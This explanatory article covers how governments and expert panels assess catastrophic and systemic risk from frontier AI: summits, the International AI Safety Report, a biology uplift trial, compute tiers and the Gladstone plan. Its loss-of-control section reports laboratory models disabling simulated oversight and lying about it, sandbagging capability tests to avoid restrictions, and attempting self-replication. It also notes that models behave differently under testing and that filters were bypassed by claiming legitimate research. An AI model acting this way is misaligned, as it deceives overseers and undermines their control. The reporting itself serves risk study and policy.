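# Catastrophic and systemic risk from frontier AI in government and expert advisory work

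## What governments mean by catastrophic and systemic AI risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, sudden harm on a very large scale. Examples include a pandemic started on purpose and a cyberattack that cuts off a region's power for weeks. Governments share no common threshold. Some lawmakers specify a number of deaths or a sum in damage, while the diplomats who first used "catastrophic" in an international text on AI left it undefined. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe could kill many thousands of people without coming close to either. Official documents also often refer to systemic risk, a term with three meanings depending on who is writing.

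Governments began to address catastrophic and systemic AI risk in earnest in 2023. Since then, ministries, parliaments, international organisations and the experts they appoint have written many reports, laws and advisory papers about it, mostly concerning the few most capable AI models of the time.

### How the subject entered government

In October 2023, a week before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, the British government published a three-part report. One part drew on intelligence assessments and looked ahead to 2025, and another came from the Government Office for Science, according to the government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The third part, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper on what the most capable models could do and what might go wrong. The UK government (2023) stated on publication that the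 paper did not represent government policy.

The paper divided the dangers into societal harms, misuse (harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about) and loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and described two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too costly. Or AI systems might act to increase their own influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The paper's assessment in 2023 was that AI systems lacked this ability. It said that AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human help, "often get stuck in loops".

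The British paper's description of agents is now out of date, though its list of dangers has held up much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, found that by late 2025 agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. *After Mythos*, a think-tank memo on American policy by Rosen and Covino, reports that in 2026 the American developer Anthropic held back a model, Mythos Preview, because it judged the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous for public release.

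At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set no numerical threshold for "catastrophic" and took on no legal duty. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country, accepting that these might differ.

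The Bletchley summit led to further summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. Its mandate also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition appeared in January 2025. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies put their names to the UK government's statement on testing, *Safety Testing* (2023). China, which had agreed to the Declaration the day before, was not among them.

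### The working vocabulary

In the British paper, frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances. In 2023 the examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, while Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 among the systems of late 2025, and newer ones have appeared since. It is also unclear how general a model must be. The British paper left out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it was too specialised. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks in biology. Whether a document covers biological design tools therefore depends on its definitions.

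Lawmakers often need a measure that is easier to count than capability, and many use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For example, a developer that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with each chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, uses 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. (FLOPS usually means operations *per second*, a measure of a computer's speed.) Compute is a rough measure of a model's ability, and it has become less accurate. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the main training run and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Longer answering time can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

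The fear that an AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon illustrates the other terms. A threat model breaks this scenario into steps: someone with an undergraduate science degree chooses a known pathogen, obtains it, does the laboratory work, produces enough of it and releases it. At each step, the analyst asks what the person could do alone and what the AI adds.

Uplift is what the AI adds to people's ability to do a task. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group only something like an internet connection, then compare how well each group does at the task. The result depends heavily on the comparison. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a baseline without generative AI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American organisation that tests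 AI models. Others ask about marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and technologies. By that measure, a very capable model can look harmless because its predecessors were nearly as capable, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with or carry out a harmful task. Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, by running uplift trials with novices, assessing how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests have become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested.

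Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. In version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is rarely clear when a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had reached one, so they added the safeguards as a precaution.

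A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and adding safeguards as the models become more capable. Under OpenAI's plan, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish such plans, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR found that nine of the twelve plans included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. The plans' effectiveness is disputed.

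Much of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, and run it on their own machines. If a company discovers after launch that a model on its own servers is good at planning biological attacks, it can add filters, block users or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can retrain the model to remove its refusals. An evaluation of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release to be useful.

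### Five recurring threat models

The same five threat models turn up across the official documents.

- Biological and chemical misuse: a person or group that lacks the expertise to make such a weapon, or to make a worse one, gets it from a model.
- Cyberattack: criminals or states use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software on which hospitals, banks or power grids depend.
- Loss of control: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people have no clear way to get it back.
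- Large-scale manipulation: somebody uses AI to produce persuasive or deceptive messages for millions of people, for instance to disrupt an election.
- Spreading failure: so many institutions depend on the same AI system, or on systems with the same flaw, that one fault hits all of them together.

Companies do not give the five equal attention. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, the most common threat models include biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the others. Only a few frameworks include manipulation, and none include spreading failure. A likely reason for that omission is that a company can test its own model on pathogens, but testing a single model would not show how many banks rely on it.

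### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

In EU law, systemic risk is a property of the most capable models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces the definition in the EU's AI Act: a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks that the Act mentions into four groups: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety including chemical and biological ones, and harmful bias. A frontier model that helps a novice make a biological weapon therefore poses a systemic risk under EU law. The *International AI Safety Report* puts biological weapons under "malicious use", so a reader who knows that report might conclude that the EU's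 duties concerning "systemic risk" leave out these weapons, when they are one of the main things those duties are for.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from wide deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. Their chapter on these risks covers the labour market and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own views and act on them. One example is employers hiring fewer young writers because AI now does some of the work, which can happen without any single model being dangerous. Job losses are not one of the four groups of risk that *Effective Mitigations* draws from the Act. An official who consulted the chapter to learn what EU law requires of developers would find material on employment and companion chatbots but nothing on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues warn of this difference in meaning in a footnote and in the glossary.

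The older sense, used in finance, concerns how failure spreads. If forty banks use the same AI model to value a certain kind of bond, and the model gets it wrong, all forty could sell in the same hour. The price would collapse, and lenders that never used the model would lose money too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), which draws on definitions from fields including finance and nuclear safety, distinguishes this case, where everyone depends on one model, from the case where several different models fail in connected ways. The banks' model could be mediocre, and might fall well below the level of capability at which the EU's rules begin to apply. But a reader with the EU definition in mind who hears a central banker warn of systemic risk from AI would think of frontier developers and their safety tests.

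### Who speaks, and with what authority

Scientific panels assess evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but its writers had full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. It is a good source for what researchers knew at a given date (December 2025 for the second edition), but not for what a government intends. If a proposal does not appear in the report, that does not mean the experts rejected it.

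When a ministry or agency pays an outside firm or institute to study a question, the consultants may recommend whatever they like, including new laws and new agencies. Their advice binds nobody, not even the agency that paid for it. News stories often obscure this by calling such a study "a government report". Parliamentary committees have more standing because their members are elected and can question ministers and company executives in public. Their recommendations carry political weight, but the government can reject them.

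Testing institutes have direct access to the models, which the others mostly lack, but they usually have no power to insist on it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has most of the federal government's technical expertise on frontier AI, yet Rosen and Covino point out that it has no statutory authority and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements also seem to cover only models that a company intends to release. The most capable models may be ones that a company uses internally for months before release, so an institute can do excellent work and still not see the systems that matter most. Rosen and Covino want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

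Regulators apply law and can compel companies to act, but much of what they publish is guidance. Capability thresholds, for example, now appear in nearly the same form at three levels of obligation. They began as voluntary promises in company frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary to sign, but it exists to help companies comply with the AI Act, and its signatories undertake to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a company that departs from its own published framework is breaking the law.

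## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it could cause harm and how to reduce the risk. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text.

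### How the experts write it

More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists review the early drafts, and then a full draft goes to an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers for the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are the report's main subject.

Bengio and colleagues explain that twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel. The countries include China but not the United States, where most frontier models come from. Panel members gave only technical feedback.

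Under the rule against recommending policy, sections on individual risks end with "challenges for policymakers", which set out choices without recommending an option. On AI tools for biology, for example, Bengio and colleagues say governments face a difficult choice between restricting open access and actively supporting development. But in the chapter on future capabilities, they call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which is mild advice.

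### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. Two shorter "key updates" appeared later that year. The first, in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

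The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, from 2026, has a narrower scope than the first, from 2025. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The 2026 edition also adds forecasts and scenarios.

The findings changed too. In late 2025, agents could reliably finish programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The research on which Bengio and colleagues draw put the 2025 limit at about two and a half hours for tasks that models could finish half of the time, so a single number for what agents can do is hard to interpret without the success rate it assumes. Bengio and colleagues also had more reports of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks.

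### Eight risks and the evidence for them

The 2026 edition sorts risks by how the harm comes about: deliberate malicious use, malfunctions (unintended failures), and systemic risks from wide use of AI across society. The table shows how strong Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence to be at the end of 2025.

| Category | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, blackmail and fake sexual images | Many documented harms, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are |
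| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | In experiments AI text can change beliefs as well as human text does; documented real-world use is not yet widespread |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations; the effect on the number of attacks is unknown |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | High scores on knowledge tests, mixed results on practical help to novices |
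| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | Documented harms, including invented legal citations and medical errors |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Laboratory experiments and theory; experts disagree widely about likelihood |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs | No effect on overall employment, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations |
| Systemic risks | Effects on human autonomy | Early signs of weaker critical thinking and too much trust in AI output |

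The evidence is strongest for harms that are already happening, such as fraud, but most of these could not kill large numbers of people. Even where incidents are common, their cause can be hard to establish. A rise in recorded cyberattacks might mean that AI is helping attackers, or that defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

Loss of control has the weakest evidence and the widest range of expert opinion. Some researchers think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that people would catch the dangerous behaviour in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or the ability to run code. The tendency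 could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

By the end of 2025, researchers had seen parts of a loss-of-control scenario in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. But agents also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably get past the identity checks for renting computers to run copies of themselves. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

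That conclusion describes the systems of 2025. In September 2026, Bengio, speaking as co-chair of a separate UN panel, said that all three conditions had come together that summer in "a real system, not a laboratory", the Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes a long time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel described the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

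Better research does not fully remove the dilemma. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a new model makes biological attacks easier. Researchers need months to design a fair trial, recruit participants, run the trial and analyse the results, and by then developers have released newer models. The ministry can then either rely on good evidence about an older model or guess about the current one. Tests before release are quicker but less trustworthy, because their scores do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model is in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap".

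Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes the timing even harder. The 2026 edition includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, all of which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible.

- Progress stalls. AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human help. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960.
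- Progress slows. AI systems are useful assistants that can work with a computer and the web but do not learn new skills well. Antibiotic discovery followed this pattern after its early breakthroughs.
- Progress continues. AI systems can finish many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, with people giving only high-level directions. Computer chips improved at a steady, rapid rate of this kind for five decades.
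- Progress accelerates. AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own, though they still mostly lag behind at physical tasks. The comparison is DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster between 2000 and 2020.

The last scenario depends partly on whether AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. Both probabilities are higher than a government would normally ignore in areas such as flood planning.

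Money is one of the main constraints on scaling up AI training. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If investors lose confidence, progress would depend more on better methods than on more computing power. Electricity and chip supply look less likely than money to stop training runs from growing before 2030.

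### Biological misuse as a threat model

The report's discussion of biological weapons shows how it estimates risk from evidence of a model's extensive knowledge, and where this method falls short. A novice trying to make such a weapon could fail at several stages.

The first is knowledge. Much of the relevant science is already public, but novices may not know where to look or how to judge what they find. AI models can gather scattered material and explain it at the right level, faster than a search engine can. Their refusals help, but researchers have got past filters by claiming to do legitimate research.

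Then the person has to get equipment and regulated materials. A model could offer advice on this but cannot supply them, and some experts argue that the material barriers remain. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to assess how much these barriers constrain people.

Laboratory work is the third stage at which an attempt can fail. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn at the bench and that written instructions tend to leave out. The need for this skill was long the best reason to think that information alone would not get a novice very far. Models can now supply some of it, for example by suggesting from an image what went wrong. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

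AI could also help someone make a known biological agent more dangerous. This depends mainly on biological tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict or design things like proteins. Researchers have used one to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Such tools used to require expertise, but developers are adding chat interfaces, and general-purpose AI agents can now operate some of them. Nobody knows how much this helps a novice compared with someone already trained.

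A survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Another study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and freely available. These figures don't measure how many people could use the tools to do harm.

The large developers added safeguards to their general-purpose models in 2025. OpenAI applied the protections for its "High" capability level for the first time, to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. The measures included filters on users' prompts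 and the models' answers.

None of the three companies had shown that its model could help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence". Waiting for proof would have exposed the public to the risk in the meantime, so adding safeguards as a precaution seems reasonable. But because they were a precaution, the safeguards don't prove that the models are dangerous.

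Direct evidence is scarce partly because it is difficult to collect legally and safely. Testing whether AI helps people make a real weapon could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results might help an attacker, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. By late 2025 the results were mixed. Anthropic had found that models without safeguards gave people substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used older models.

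### The trial with 153 novices

The best public test so far of whether AI helps in a real laboratory came out fifteen days after the 2026 edition. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

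Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Every participant had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

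The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within what chance would produce. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

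Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

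These results are evidence against a very large effect for this kind of user with these models. They are also a reason to be cautious about test scores. Participants could use o3, which had beaten 94% of experts at virology troubleshooting, but having access to it did not increase the number who finished. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a bad answer and ask a better question. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

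The trial found no significant difference, but it does not rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The result also does not directly measure the chance of an attack. The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, the AI group probably did worse than it could have because participants had little practice in getting good answers from the models, could not use them outside the sessions, and, in the case of 40% of participants, never uploaded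 an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial's main limitation now is the age of its models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left. Mistakes with genetic sequences were one of the main obstacles, and newer models may make fewer of them. People are also becoming more skilled at using AI. The estimate of 1.4 is a useful baseline for mid-2025, but applying it to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to assume that the uplift has grown in line with test scores, because the trial found a gap between scores and practical help.

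### Criticisms and replies

In October 2025 the report's writers argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the day of the 2026 launch. They responded with the key updates. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recounts a suggestion from researchers at the Oxford Martin School that AI safety institutes around the world jointly produce annual or twice-yearly reports. A shorter interval would help, but the conclusion on loss of control was out of date within months of publication, so even a report every six months would need corrections in between. Organisers were still presenting the February edition in September 2026, at Daystar University in Kenya, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

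After consultation, Bengio and colleagues dropped several subjects from the report in 2026. They argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high and that the UN panel could cover the rest. Pouget and Dennis, two policy researchers, recommend that the UN panel cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks, so that as many countries as possible take part. None of the narrower report's eight risk sections is about the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians, although Bengio told Transformer that this subject gets less attention than it deserves.

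A third objection is that reports worded to win agreement among many experts can give too little space to unlikely disasters. Critics have long said the same of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which otherwise praises the IPCC's process, IPCC reports often favour expected outcomes with numerical estimates in order to reach agreement.

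The International AI Safety Report discusses extinction, but it tends to set "some experts" against "others" without indicating how many hold each view or whose arguments are better. A minister could use it to support almost any position on loss of control. The interim report justified this by saying that a scientific consensus was still forming, so in many cases it would offer a snapshot of agreement and disagreement instead of a confident view. That is a fair account of the science, and a made-up consensus would be worse. But this approach leaves the hardest judgement to officials, who are less able to make it than the people who wrote the report.

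The decision not to recommend policy adds to that burden. Bengio replies that the next step belongs to elected governments. He says risks are growing faster than the means of managing them, and the ball is "in the hands of the policymakers". The rule probably also makes it easier for countries with very different AI policies, such as China and Britain, to nominate experts to the same panel. If the report made recommendations, governments that rejected them might reject the evidence too. But the rule also means that when the report identifies a gap in safeguards, such as the 97% of surveyed biological tools that have none, it does not propose who should close it.

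## Two reports for the US government in 2024

In 2024 two outside teams gave the US government very different advice on AI. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, told the State Department that the danger was urgent and that Congress should ban the training of models above a certain size. The RAND Corporation, a large research institute, told the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make several known kinds of catastrophe worse, but that there was too little evidence to say how likely this was. Neither report stated government policy.

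### Gladstone's commission and its two dangers

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone, began briefing American officials on AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024), many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. The brothers eventually found an interested office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and published its plan in March 2024.

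The plan in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. They included American, British and Canadian officials, cloud company staff, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the frontier laboratories.

They concentrated on two dangers. One was weaponisation, in which somebody uses AI to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, perhaps after stealing the model from its American developer. The other was loss of control, which they traced to a failure of alignment. In this scenario, an AI system has goals that differ from those its developers intended and becomes too capable for anyone to contain. This account of loss of control leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI that the British government had described in 2023.

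Harris and colleagues argued that competition makes both dangers worse. The first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at all economically and strategically important work, might take most of the profits. Each company therefore has a strong reason to make its models more capable quickly, and much less reason to spend money on safety or protecting its models from theft. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others, so Gladstone wanted rules that applied to all of them.

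### The five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, which Harris and colleagues call "lines of effort". The early measures were meant to buy time for new laws.

- Interim safeguards, over one to three years: an observatory to follow advanced AI, temporary safety rules for developers, a task force to oversee them, and controls on exports of AI chips.
- Preparedness: training for officials, warning signs of an AI emergency, and contingency plans for particular scenarios.
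- Research: federal money for AI safety and security, and technical standards.
- Law, after about four years: a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to license the development and deployment of models, along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.
- International agreement: safeguards in international law, an agency to check that countries comply, and joint control of the chip supply chain with allies.

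Gladstone also wanted the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail sentences for offenders.

Harris and colleagues used a "breakout timeline" to choose between stricter and looser rules. This is how long an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Their example aimed for at least 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. A simplified calculation gives a rough limit on the number of chips this would allow. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Spread over 18 months (about 4.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds), that is about 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. If a chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 1,100 chips would be enough, so a regulator would have to prevent unlicensed groups from using more than that.

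### How the compute tiers would apply to later models

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) discusses how training compute is usually used, which is to filter which models face duties such as reporting and evaluation. Gladstone's example also included a cap above which training would be illegal. The numbers in the table come from *On the Gladstone Report*, a March 2024 review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

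| Tier | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment in the example | Models that would fall in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10<sup>23</sup> | Developers may publish the weights | Small and older models |
| 2 | 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Developers check the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; 70% puts a model in Tier 3 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 3 | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | Strict safety and security duties; developers must protect the weights | GPT-3.5 (2022), DeepSeek's R1 (2025) |
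| 4 | 10<sup>25</sup> and above | Too risky to develop for now | GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3.1 405B (2024), the largest models of 2025 and 2026 |

The tiers would have outlawed models that already existed. GPT-4 was at about twice the Tier 4 limit. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs breach a threshold*. TIME, by contrast, described the example limit as just above GPT-4. Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers illustrated a method and none was a recommendation. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

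Companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, but it can be roughly estimated from cost. The *International AI Safety Report* put the largest training runs at about $500 million in computing. If an hour on a chip costs $2 and the chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 36 times the Tier 4 limit. The next generation, at a projected $1 billion to $10 billion, would use roughly 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the same prices. Under Gladstone's plan, the leading models of 2025 and 2026 would have been illegal unless the new agency had raised the limit, which it could do once there was enough evidence of safety. Mowshowitz thought 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP was the lowest realistic level for a ban.

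DeepSeek's R1 shows a different weakness of a cap on compute. DeepSeek built it on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A standard estimate of the training compute is six times the product of these numbers, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is less than a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet R1 is much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics. A cap would have blocked GPT-4 but allowed R1, although DeepSeek could not have published R1's weights. Gladstone anticipated this problem and suggested in its plan that the agency could look into blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. It conceded that this might harm American companies and prove unworkable.

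### Objections to Gladstone's plan

Interviews can reveal problems that companies do not advertise. In a summary that Mowshowitz reproduces, Edouard Harris wrote that staff at one laboratory had a running joke that their security was so bad they were doing more to help America's adversaries than the adversaries were doing themselves. That is a good reason to inspect the laboratory, but it does not show how common poor security is. Mowshowitz, who already shared most of Gladstone's worries, noted that the plan's account of unprepared laboratories relied on three people out of about 200, and that a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried. He wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their laboratory was unprepared.

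Gladstone also asked "a handful" of frontier researchers how likely it was that the world would end up on a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. A group this small cannot represent the field. Nobody could check the answers when the year ended, because the question was about being on a path to catastrophe.

A Delphi study is a more systematic way to collect opinions. Experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. MIT Sloan describes one on AI risks with 272 experts. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used the method with 24 experts to find promising legal and policy measures. The results are still opinions, but readers can see how widely the experts agree.

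Not all outside experts dismissed Gladstone's findings. The computer scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats", according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

The company had a commercial interest in one of its recommendations, because it runs briefings on AI for government employees and the plan called for heavy investment in educating officials. Mark Beall, the third author, had left the company to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the plan came out and did not disclose its funding commitments. Mowshowitz wrote that Gladstone had no funding from or links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that critics often accuse of steering AI policy. The Harris brothers cited having founded a technology start-up as evidence that they were not hostile to the industry.

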